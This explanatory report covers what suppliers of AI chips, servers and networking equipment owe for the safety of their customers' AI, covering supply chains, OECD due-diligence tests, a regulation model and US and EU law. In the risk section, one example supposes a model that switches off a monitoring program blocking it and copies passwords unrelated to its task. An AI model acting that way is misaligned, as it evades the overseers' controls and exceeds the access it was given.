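# What suppliers of AI chips and networking equipment are expected to do about safety and risk

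## Who supplies AI hardware and what can go wrong with its use

Artificial intelligence (AI) hardware consists of the specialised chips, servers and networking equipment that companies use to train and run AI models. Hardware suppliers design, make or distribute this equipment. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco and Arista are among the best known. They sell mostly to companies that build AI models or rent computers to those that do. Safety governance means the policies, roles and decisions by which a company limits the harm that AI systems do to people and society. It is an unusual task for a hardware supplier because most of those systems belong to others.

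*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation receiving the inputs is downstream. Chip designers are far upstream, and the people who use a chatbot are far downstream. Cen and colleagues started with 36 developers of large models, traced the developers' dealings through more than 13,000 public documents, and identified about 9,700 distinct parties. They prefer the term "network" to "chain" because the same company can be upstream in one deal and downstream in the next, and money can flow in loops.

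### What the chips and the network do

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training means repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference means running the finished model for users. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, does far more of these operations at once than an ordinary processor. Some accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips first developed for rendering images. Others are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one purpose and can't be reconfigured after manufacture. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are ASICs.

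People in the field call computing capacity "compute" and often count it in H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

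No single chip can train a leading model in a useful time. *Artificial intelligence*, a 2024 University of Cambridge article about a report on governing compute, cites the report's co-lead author Haydn Belfield, who described AI supercomputers as tens of thousands of networked chips in one data centre. The chips need the network to combine their results at every training step. In the simplest arrangement, N groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different examples. Group *i* calculates a list of corrections gᵢ, with one number for each weight. Every group must then apply the same average, (g₁ + … + g_N)/N, before it can begin the next step.

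For a model with 70 billion weights, each list of corrections takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. A network port that carries 800 gigabits a second moves 100 gigabytes a second, so one port would need 1.4 seconds to send the list once, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Engineers spread the traffic over many links and transfer data while the chips are still calculating, but a slow or broken link can still leave thousands of expensive chips waiting.

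Interconnects and switches carry this traffic. Interconnects are very fast, short links between chips in the same server or rack. Switches join the servers into a cluster by taking in data on one port and sending it out on another. The back-end network runs between the AI servers, while the front-end network connects the cluster to its users and to other systems. According to the market researcher Dell'Oro Group, sales of back-end switches passed sales of front-end switches for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, about three years after AI back-end networks emerged.

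### One cluster from design to use

Colossus 1, a data centre that began operating in 2024, is a convenient example of an AI cluster. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Contracts and support agreements partly determine how much each party in the supply chain learns about the next, but the type of product sets rough limits.

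Nvidia designed the chips but leaves the manufacturing to other companies. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, with Nvidia's share the largest. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Epoch AI estimates that networking has made up 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre business in recent years. A designer knows how many chips it has sold and who paid for them. But many chips go first to a server builder, and in those cases the invoice does not have to name the company that will run them.

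Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this market, with a record 72.5% share in the second quarter of 2026 according to the research firm TrendForce, which counts only companies that manufacture for others (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). The market researcher IDC also counts chipmakers with their own factories, and on that definition Zeng (2026) expected TSMC's share to reach 44% in 2026. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all depend on foundries for their most advanced chips, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes continuing shortages of the manufacturing processes that AI chips need. A foundry knows the chip's layout and the size of the order, but it has little reason to know which data centre the chip will end up in.

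Memory makers supply stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it weights and data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main producers. They sell to the chip designer or its manufacturing partner, so they know about as little as the foundry does about how the chips are finally used.

Server builders assemble accelerators, memory, ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling into working machines. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, report that Dell took 13.4% of worldwide server revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Supermicro 6.1%. Contract manufacturers that sell directly to large buyers, without a well-known brand, took 53.9%. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion, more than half of the total, at an average price of nearly $170,200 each. A server builder that deals directly with the operator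 knows the configuration and usually the delivery address, and it may visit the site to install or repair machines. A large order of GPU servers with dense networking suggests AI work, but the builder cannot tell from the order which model the customer means to train.

The switch market is less concentrated than the foundry market. According to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), sales of data-centre switches that use Ethernet, the common networking standard, were $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia had 21.5% of sales and Arista 20.7%, and Cisco's figures imply a share of about 18%. In back-end networks alone, Dell'Oro Group ranked the contract manufacturer Celestica first in the second quarter, closely followed by Nvidia, with Arista third and Cisco fourth. Broadcom is absent from that ranking because it sells chips that go into other companies'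 switches. A network vendor can infer the size of a cluster from the number of ports, and its support staff may see traffic volumes and faults. But the traffic is a stream of numbers, so it would be hard to tell from it whether a model is for medicine or weapons.

Manufacturers sell some equipment through distributors, which often resell it to smaller customers or in countries where the manufacturer has no sales office. The distributor knows its buyer's name, address and stated purpose, but the manufacturer may know only what the distributor reports. Neither necessarily learns of a later resale.

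The cloud operator owns or leases the finished cluster and rents out time on it. Ownership is concentrated here too. Epoch AI estimates that the largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An operator has its customers' account details and can measure how many chips they use, for how long and at what power, so a large training run is hard to hide from it. It does not ordinarily read customers' data or models.

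SpaceXAI, which develops AI models itself, owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as the user. A supplier that looked only at the purchaser would have missed the company using the hardware.

The model developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to release it. If it offers the model as an online service, it can examine what users ask and what the model answers, but it mostly loses that ability if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. The user may be a person using a chatbot or a company that builds the model into its own product.

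Nvidia's sales are spreading beyond a few large customers. Between 2024 and early 2026, its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to disclosures that Epoch AI collected. A supplier can know five customers very well. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to newer AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to this second, far more scattered group had nearly tripled in a year. Stolarski, of IDC, likewise sees demand for servers spreading to specialised cloud companies, state-backed programmes and ordinary businesses.

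Outsiders know even less, because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. Cen and colleagues' map leaves out private deals.

### Four kinds of risk

The use of AI hardware can lead to harm in four ways: through flaws in the product, diversion to forbidden buyers, harmful use by lawful buyers, and dangerous behaviour by models that developers train on it. Suppliers also have duties over labour conditions, minerals and energy in chip manufacturing, which *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length, but those are separate from the safety of the AI that the hardware makes possible.

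Product flaws are the type of problem most familiar to engineers. Suppose two companies rent parts of the same server, and a fault in the chip's memory protection lets one copy the other's model weights. The supplier created the fault and can usually fix it, or at least warn its customers, regardless of what they were using the server for.

Diversion means passing goods to a buyer, place or use that the terms of sale or the law do not allow. The chip itself works as designed. A distributor might order servers for a data centre in a country where sales are legal, then ship them to a buyer in a country under export controls. The rules on which customers are permitted can also change. A December 2025 entry in Cen and colleagues' data records that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China.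 By November 2026, secwatch.observer notes, Nvidia was assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

Harmful use by lawful buyers is harder for a seller to recognise. A police force may buy servers legally, then use face recognition to track members of a religious minority. The sale breaks no export rule, and the order might look much like one from a hospital. In the University of Cambridge article, Belfield expected users of compute to engage in "a mixture of beneficial, benign and harmful activities", and the same servers can be used for all three.

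A model can behave dangerously even if nobody intends harm, the buyer of the chips obeys the law and the chips work correctly. For example, a developer might train a model to carry out software tasks without supervision, and the model might switch off a monitoring program that blocks it and copy passwords unrelated to its task. Hardware is relevant to this risk because the most capable models need very large clusters of chips. The report behind the Cambridge article therefore floated limits on how many other chips each AI chip can connect to, and a rule that several parties must consent before a particularly risky training run can start. The report called these ideas exploratory and acknowledged possible drawbacks, including leaks of proprietary data and slower progress on useful AI.

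One of the four kinds of problem can lead to another. A thief who uses a flaw in a server to steal a model may go on to misuse it. But a remedy for one kind often does not address another. For example, a software patch will not stop a buyer from reselling hardware, and checking a buyer's identity does not show how a model will behave after training.

### Suppliers that also build models

Several hardware suppliers also develop models. Of the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but not AMD, are among the 36 model developers that Cen and colleagues started with. Google is the clearest example. According to Epoch AI, it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the TPUs it designs for itself. It trains its own Gemini models, and in 2026 Anthropic, which develops competing models, became a customer for its chips.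 Google has only a partial view of what Anthropic does, but it chooses the training data and safety tests for Gemini itself.

Nvidia is moving the same way. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its co-founder Jensen Huang (2026) announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. Huang promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Once the purchase is complete, Nvidia will design chips, release its own models and host other developers' models. As a host, it will have to make decisions that don't arise in selling chips, such as what to do when someone uploads a model meant for fraud.

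## Deciding how far a supplier's responsibility reaches

Most attempts to say what a company owes for harm done by its customers start from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Harvard professor John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the Principles' test in its guidelines for multinational companies. In January 2026 it approved a version for AI, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which is addressed to chipmakers, distributors and network equipment vendors as well as to companies that build AI systems.

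Both texts are voluntary, and courts use their own tests to decide liability. A company that follows the texts carries out due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting harm linked to its operations, products and business relationships. How much it then has to do depends on how it is involved in the harm.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

A company causes a harm if its own activities are enough to produce it, as when a chipmaker's recruiting software rejects women. It contributes to a harm if its activities combine with someone else's to produce it, or if they lead, help or encourage another party to cause it. It is directly linked to a harm if it has neither caused nor contributed to it, but the harm was caused by a business partner and involves the company's products, services or operations.

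| Involvement | What the company should do | Remedy for harm already done |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| Contributes | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Provide or cooperate in it, for its own part of the harm |
| Directly linked | Use its leverage to get the other party to prevent or reduce the harm | None required, though it may choose to help |

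Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of a customer or other business partner. A company first works out how it is involved in a harm, and its leverage then affects what it should do. Leverage alone does not make it responsible. A company that is linked to a harm but has little leverage should try to gain more, for example by acting with others.

A company can be directly linked to a harm several steps away in its supply chain. The OECD's 2018 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, which covers all industries, gives the example of a company whose products contain cobalt mined by children. The company can be directly linked to the child labour even if the cobalt passed through a smelter and a trader first. By the same logic, a chipmaker may be linked to what a cloud operator's tenant does with chips sold through a distributor. But the harm has to be connected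 to the product. In a letter to the OECD, Ruggie (2017) explained that he had put "directly" before "linked" to exclude harms connected only to the business relationship. If a conglomerate buys switches for its bank while its mining arm drives villagers off their land, the switch vendor is not linked to the evictions.

For a hardware supplier, the distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it usually matters most, because a company that contributes owes part of the remedy. The OECD counts only substantial contributions, not minor or trivial ones. Its 2018 guidance lists three factors to weigh: how far the company encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known of it, and how far anything it did reduced the risk. Having a business relationship, or only creating the general conditions in which harm is possible, does not necessarily amount to contribution.

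In one OECD example, a retailer sets a delivery date that it knows from similar orders the factory cannot meet, and it also restricts subcontracting. The factory's workers then do excessive overtime. Although the factory sets the shifts, the retailer may still be contributing to the overtime because it raised the risk, could foresee the result and did nothing to reduce the risk.

A company's failure to act can also count, because the UN principles define a company's activities to include omissions. The OECD's AI guidance gives the example of a company developing a system to detect skin cancer. It buys labelled images from a firm whose workers go through thousands of pictures, some of them graphic, with no mental-health support. At first the company is only linked to the workers' distress, but if it keeps buying and takes no steps, it may come to be contributing to it. The OECD does not say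 how long that would take. Its example also concerns a buyer, which can press for change by threatening to take its money elsewhere, whereas a hardware supplier would have to threaten to turn down a customer's money.

### One product, two buyers

The OECD's most useful scenarios for a seller involve a fictional company, Company X, which makes an AI system for monitoring workers. The system gathers data from cameras, emails, laptop programs and internal messages. It can flag workers who seem tired, behave aggressively towards colleagues or often speak badly of the company.

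Company X sells the system to a company that uses it in a warehouse. The buyer has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It uses the system's analysis of workers' moods to help decide whom to dismiss, and it dismisses those it believes are organising a union. The OECD concludes that Company X is contributing to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the buyer's record made it even more likely.

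In the other scenario, an academic institution gets the same system for a study of worker productivity but also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD says Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was not likely to cause harm and nothing marked the buyer as high-risk. Under the OECD's definitions, Company X would be directly linked to the harm, and so would have a reason to press the institution to stop.

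The product is identical in the two cases, including its missing safeguards, so the difference must come from the buyer's record and stated purpose. This is awkward for a supplier that wants to classify its products only once. In the warehouse case, the OECD also counted it against Company X that it had built a product for surveillance. An ordinary server has no such purpose, so it is unclear whether a buyer's bad record would be enough on its own to establish contribution.

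### Competing readings of "contribute"

Ruggie wrote his 2017 letter partly to answer two papers that read the test more narrowly. According to Ruggie, one of them, Debevoise and Enodo's discussion draft *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), based the terms on two separate grounds, risk and benefit, so that a company could be directly linked to a harm only if it benefited from it. He replied that this added a new and arbitrary element. In his view, the categories lie on a continuum, and a company has to judge all the circumstances together: whether it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, what it could or should have known, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were.

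In the other paper, a group of banks argued that a bank would generally not contribute to harm arising from its clients' operations, based on the nature of the financial product. Ruggie said that this "defies common logic". A chipmaker could make nearly the same argument, that chips are general-purpose goods and so selling them can never contribute to what buyers do. On Ruggie's reading, the nature of the product is one circumstance among several and can't settle the matter alone.

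Even Ruggie and the OECD leave room for disagreement. Ruggie's list includes enabling a harm, and a large cluster plainly enables the training of a dangerous model. The OECD also counts facilitating a harm, but not merely creating the general conditions for one, and a chip sale could be described either way. None of the OECD's examples of the test involves a hardware seller, so suppliers have to argue from the test's factors.

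The severity of a harm affects what a company should do and how soon, but not whether the company is involved. Ruggie objected for this reason when an OECD draft used the word "significant" to define contribution. A supplier may have only a direct link to a catastrophe in which its chips were used, yet contribute to a much smaller harm by helping a customer read a few employees' private messages.

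### Four hardware sales

Suppose a vendor sells standard switches to a university, and a research group later uses the campus network to develop software that guesses students' religion from camera footage. The vendor did not contribute to the harm, because it did not encourage the project, had no reason to expect it, and sold nothing especially suited to it. The switches carried the data, so a strict reader would find a direct link to the harm, while others might think a switch too remote to count. The answer makes little practical difference, because even a directly linked vendor owes no remedy, and both the UN and the OECD let companies with many customers concentrate on those where the risk is greatest. The vendor should raise any complaint it receives with the university, but nobody could reasonably expect it to have vetted the research group in advance.

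A cluster is a harder case. Suppose a developer with no published safety policy orders 20,000 accelerators. The missing policy is a warning sign, but no harm has yet occurred, and the developer may have an internal policy or may be training a model to forecast the weather. Once a supplier's checks flag a customer as high-risk, the OECD wants the supplier to ask the customer directly which standards it has committed to, what risks it has found and what it is doing about them. If the answers give too little information, the supplier can turn to academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups. A supplier that did all this and found nothing alarming would be only directly linked to a later harm. If the developer had announced that it would release a model for breaking into computers without safeguards, and the supplier helped to design the cluster anyway, the supplier would plausibly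 have contributed to the harm.

Most real orders would fall between those two. For an ordinary sale, the case against holding the supplier responsible seems stronger, because a supplier cannot foresee the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. It can still be argued that the supplier's part is substantial, since nobody trains a leading model without such a cluster. The supplier's defence weakens if the customer refuses to answer even basic questions, because the supplier then knows that it is selling without that information.

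In the third sale, a police force asks a supplier to adapt servers and network equipment to match faces from thousands of street cameras against a watchlist. The supplier knows how the equipment will be used, and its engineers tailor it to that use. If the force has a record of tracking a religious minority and the supplier adds no safeguards, the case resembles Company X's sale to the warehouse operator, and the supplier is probably contributing to any abuse. But not all police surveillance is abusive. If a judge must approve each watchlist and the supplier builds in logs that an independent body can inspect, abuse is less likely and the supplier has a smaller part in any that occurs.

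How much customising extends a supplier's responsibility is open to dispute. Adding ports to cope with video traffic differs from tuning a system to pick out one ethnic group, and the OECD sets no threshold between the two. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports on a discussion in Singapore about AI developers, in which participants compared suppliers of raw materials with makers of components. In their view, a component maker with significant design input would bear more liability, partly because it may be the only party that knows the component's flaws. Applied to hardware, the comparison suggests that a supplier that adapts a cluster to one customer's surveillance system has moved some way towards the position of a component maker.

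For the last sale, suppose a company orders more servers after journalists and a human rights group credibly report that it uses the ones it already bought to pick out dissidents for arrest. The supplier can now foresee the harm, even if it couldn't at the first sale. Under the OECD's 2018 guidance, claims don't have to be fully verified to trigger a further assessment, so the supplier can't wait for a court judgment. Filling the order without asking questions would probably count as contributing to the harm. If the supplier puts the order on hold, presses for changes and sees them happen, it may remain only linked to the harm.

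If the supplier's efforts to influence the customer fail, it should consider ending the relationship under the UN principles, after weighing the harm this might do, for example to a hospital that depends on the same servers. Ruggie (2016) also wrote that ending the relationship must be an option, particularly where abuses are severe and no progress is evident within a reasonable time. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable, and about whether a supplier contributes to the abuses by repairing and updating servers it has already delivered while it argues about a second batch.

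### Arguments over upstream responsibility

The test assumes that sellers bear some responsibility for what buyers do, which not everyone accepts. When the OECD was revising its guidelines for multinationals, its business advisory committee (BIAC) objected to "sell-side due diligence", meaning checks on how customers will use a product. BIAC's *Comments on the proposed changes to the OECD MNE Guidelines* (2022) argued that the idea went beyond existing international standards, and that it was unclear why, or to what degree, companies should account for end use.

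The first complaint is weak. The UN principles of 2011 already mention clients' circumstances as a source of risk that companies should look into. The UN human rights office's paper for technology companies, *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020), covered this subject two years before the committee wrote. The question of degree is a much stronger objection, and most of the serious arguments on both sides are about it.

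The case for giving suppliers wide responsibility begins with the fact that most developers depend, directly or through a cloud operator, on a handful of chip designers. Cen and colleagues describe control as concentrated at the top of the AI supply chain, while use and risk spread rapidly at the bottom. The OECD suggests that chipmakers may be control points, which are stages of a supply chain where a few companies deal with many others, so checks made there reach many companies. It also notes that customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave a chipmaker, which makes the chipmaker's conditions unusually hard to refuse.

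But the OECD developed the idea of control points mainly for companies checking where their inputs come from. An electronics firm that cannot visit every mine can check the smelter, because the smelter sees the ore come in. A chipmaker has similar reach over the companies it supplies but less information, and it would have to vouch for uses that its customers may not have chosen yet. Those customers can also have leverage over the chipmaker. A supplier that earns much of its revenue from a few customers, as Nvidia has done, will think hard before it threatens one of them.

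In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain its "accountability horizon". They were writing about software and online services, which pass data to one another as they run. The horizon is probably nearer for hardware suppliers, because a chip can work for years without sending anything back to its maker, whereas a company that offers a model online handles every request.

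Suppliers partly control how much they know, though. A supplier can ask on the order form what the equipment is for, or require its distributors to name their buyers. If ignorance were a complete excuse, suppliers would have a reason not to ask, but the OECD's wording, "could or should have known", removes that reason.

People may also treat a problem as someone else's even when they can see it clearly. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often did not think that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were within their power, ability or responsibility to address, and they believed some of that work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. Hardware engineers are further from the final use than most people who build AI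 software, so they are unlikely to feel more responsible, but interviews about software can't establish that.

Opponents of a wide responsibility also point out that the goods are general-purpose. An accelerator does the same arithmetic whether it is processing pictures of tumours or pictures of protesters, so its designer can hardly remove one use and keep the other. This is a good reason not to blame suppliers for the design, but a weaker argument against holding them responsible for a particular sale, where they know the buyer, the delivery address and often the stated purpose.

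Profit is a weak basis for holding suppliers responsible, though a popular one, because electricity companies and landlords also profit from AI and few people would hold them responsible for what a model does. Money matters more in deciding how much due diligence a company can be expected to do. The OECD wants due diligence to be proportionate to a company's resources, and a business with Nvidia's revenue can pay for investigations that would ruin a small distributor.

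A more serious objection is that suppliers may be the wrong judges. A leading chip designer could shut a developer out of the field by refusing to sell to it, without a hearing or an appeal. Some suppliers, such as Google, also have a conflict of interest because they sell chips to rival model developers, and they could present a refusal made for commercial reasons as a safety measure. Voters can remove a government that abuses such a power, but they have no comparable control over a supplier.

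Governments cannot always be relied on to prevent abuse, because they may be the abusers. If a state orders its police to track a minority, no public authority is likely to stop them. This is why the UN principles apply to companies whether or not states meet their own duties. Suppliers also have milder options than refusal, such as asking questions and writing conditions into contracts. They could publish their criteria and let customers contest decisions, which would make arbitrary refusals harder but would not remove the conflict of interest. It would be best to limit suppliers' responsibility to severe harms for which there is good evidence, and not to have them judge whether a customer's business is worthwhile.

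A refused buyer may go to a rival, and then the supplier has lost a sale without protecting anyone. How likely this is depends on the product. A buyer could replace one vendor of data-centre switches with another fairly easily, but fewer companies sell leading accelerators. If one of them refused, the buyer might lose months or have to accept weaker chips, and the delay would have some value if regulators or the buyer's own staff could use the time.

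The existence of rivals does not excuse a supplier under the OECD's test. In the example of the retailer and the overworked factory, the OECD does not consider whether another retailer would have set the same impossible deadline. Rivals matter more when a supplier is choosing how to respond. If they will supply what one company refuses to, common standards or a law will do more good than a lone refusal, and the OECD encourages companies to build leverage together where competition law allows it.

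### What a duty on one company does to the others

If every company in the chain has duties, the chip designer, server builder, distributor and cloud operator may all question the same customer. The OECD says that each enterprise should do its part and not shift its responsibility to others. Putting the whole duty on the company closest to the harm would conflict with that principle, though it is tempting. The OECD also promotes checks at control points, partly to avoid duplicated effort.

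Economic theory gives a reason for caution. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two companies that build a product one after the other. The upstream company develops a general-purpose AI model and brings its safety to a level b₀. The downstream company adapts the model for a particular market and raises its safety to b₁. In the simplest version, more safety brings in more revenue, each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, and the upstream company receives a share s of the revenue:

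upstream profit = s·b₁ − b₀²

downstream profit = (1 − s)·b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

With an even split, s is one half. Without regulation, each company adds safety until any more would cost it more than it would earn. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's existing level of 0.5. The upstream company can stop investing, because its partner has to reach 0.49 regardless. The downstream company makes the whole investment, at a cost of 0.2401, and receives 0.245, which leaves a profit of about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. The upstream company's profit rises to 0.245, and the rule has lowered the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

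The calculation above holds the revenue split fixed. In the paper, the companies bargain over the split after they learn of the rule, and a floor of 0.49 still backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind and any division that gives both companies some revenue, at least one floor below the unregulated level will backfire, though a floor at or above that level cannot. They also numerically solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Floors sometimes backfired there too, mostly when they were just under the unregulated level and fell mainly on the downstream company.

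Duties on both companies can work much better. If the upstream company must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the downstream company must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a promise to do the same without regulation to make it binding, because once the upstream company had invested its 0.5, the downstream company would earn most by adding only 0.25.

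In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the downstream rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own controls. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law and cannot determine whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability.

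Two of its assumptions may not fit when the upstream company sells hardware. The first is that the companies share revenue. A chipmaker normally gets a fixed price, and the safety of the model its customer trains makes little difference to that sale. If s is zero in the equations, the upstream company invests nothing in safety, so it has nothing to withdraw when the law regulates the developer. Regulating the developer is then less likely to backfire, but the market also gives the chipmaker no reason to contribute to safety, which is an argument for giving it some duties directly. A supplier that owns part of its customer, or rents out its chips for a share of the income, is closer to the upstream company in the model.

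The other assumption is that safety is a single quantity, so one company's work can replace the other's. Much of the work in AI supply chains can't be substituted this way. Better memory protection in a chip does not reduce the testing needed to find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and a developer cannot make up for a chipmaker's neglect of memory protection. The law therefore has to assign each task to the company that can do it.

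The result applies best to customer checks, because several companies can do much the same check on the same buyer. If the law made cloud operators investigate their tenants and required nothing of anyone else, a chip designer might well stop asking cloud operators who their tenants are. Only the cloud operators would then be checking, and if the rule were weak, tenants could face less scrutiny than before the law. A law that regulates cloud operators should therefore also specify what chip designers must still find out for themselves.

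## What the law requires and when a supplier can be sued

Some laws require companies to take steps in advance, such as publishing a safety plan, and a regulator can penalise a company that fails to comply even if nobody has been hurt. Liability arises after a harm, when an injured person sues and a court decides who should pay.

The law requires hardware suppliers to do little in advance about the safety of their customers' AI, because recent AI laws mostly bind the companies that develop or use AI systems. The strictest rules on selling chips are export controls, which restrict who may receive the chips. Suppliers' liability is less settled. Two US rulings in 2026 are closely relevant to hardware suppliers, but they concern religious persecution in China and the war in Ukraine rather than the behaviour of an AI model.

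### Which AI laws reach hardware

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. It also covers importers and distributors, but only of AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Chips and switches without a model do not do this, so distributing them does not make a firm a "distributor" under the Act.

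Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act covers suppliers of parts for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, policing and medicine. The provider of such a system must make a written agreement with any third party whose components, tools or services go into it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

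If a company builds an accelerator board into a scanner that detects tumours, it has to show that the scanner is accurate and robust. To do that, it may need to know the board's error rates and be told about any firmware change that alters numerical results. The board's maker would have to agree terms with the company for supplying that information, but would not have to test the scanner or vet the hospitals that buy it.

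It is less clear whether Article 25(4) covers chips in a data centre. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, mentions components that providers incorporate for purposes including model training. A chip that runs a hiring system every day is arguably used in that system. That is harder to argue for a chip that trained the model two years ago, and the chip's maker may never have dealt with the provider.

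Enforcement also looks weak. The Act's list of fines does not mention Article 25(4), and a company that only supplies components is not one of the "operators" whose infringements member states must penalise. Providers will probably enforce Article 25(4) themselves by refusing to buy without an agreement. They may not start soon, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

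However, a hardware company can become a provider. A server builder that sells a rack with face-recognition software under its own brand takes on a provider's duties for that system. Nvidia and Google are also providers of any general-purpose models they release in the EU. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them. For the most capable of these models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties come from building the model, so they apply equally to companies that don't make chips.

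The EU's corporate due diligence directive seems more promising because it turns parts of the UN and OECD standards into law. Following amendments in February 2026, it will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. These companies will have to look for harm to people and the environment in their own operations and their "chain of activities".

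That chain includes mining and manufacturing upstream, but downstream it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of the product by partners acting for the company, not what customers do with it. A large chip designer might therefore have to investigate a mine that supplies metal for its circuit boards, but not a police force that uses the boards to track a minority.

The directive requires even less for export-controlled goods. Once the authorities have authorised an export under the EU's rules on weapons or on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), the directive also stops covering the product's distribution, transport and storage. Presumably this is because a government has already examined the sale, though it can only examine the buyer and use named in the application, and a distributor may divert the goods later. If that happens, export-control law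 may require the manufacturer to act, but the directive does not.

California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be similar to California's law and covers much the same large developers.

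Both laws bind developers only. A company that sells the chips for a 10²⁶-operation training run has no obligations under either, unless it also trains such a model itself, as Google or Nvidia might. A supplier can often tell that a customer is equipped for a run of that size, but neither law requires it to ask whether the customer is complying. For example, a cluster of 200,000 H100 chips has about the capacity of Colossus 1 in early 2025. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At an average of 40% of that peak, the cluster would complete 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass the threshold in about two weeks.

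In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would not have placed this duty on companies that only sell the equipment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the state's later law contains no such rule.

### Cisco v. Doe

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, sued Cisco in 2011 over its alleged part in their persecution. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026).

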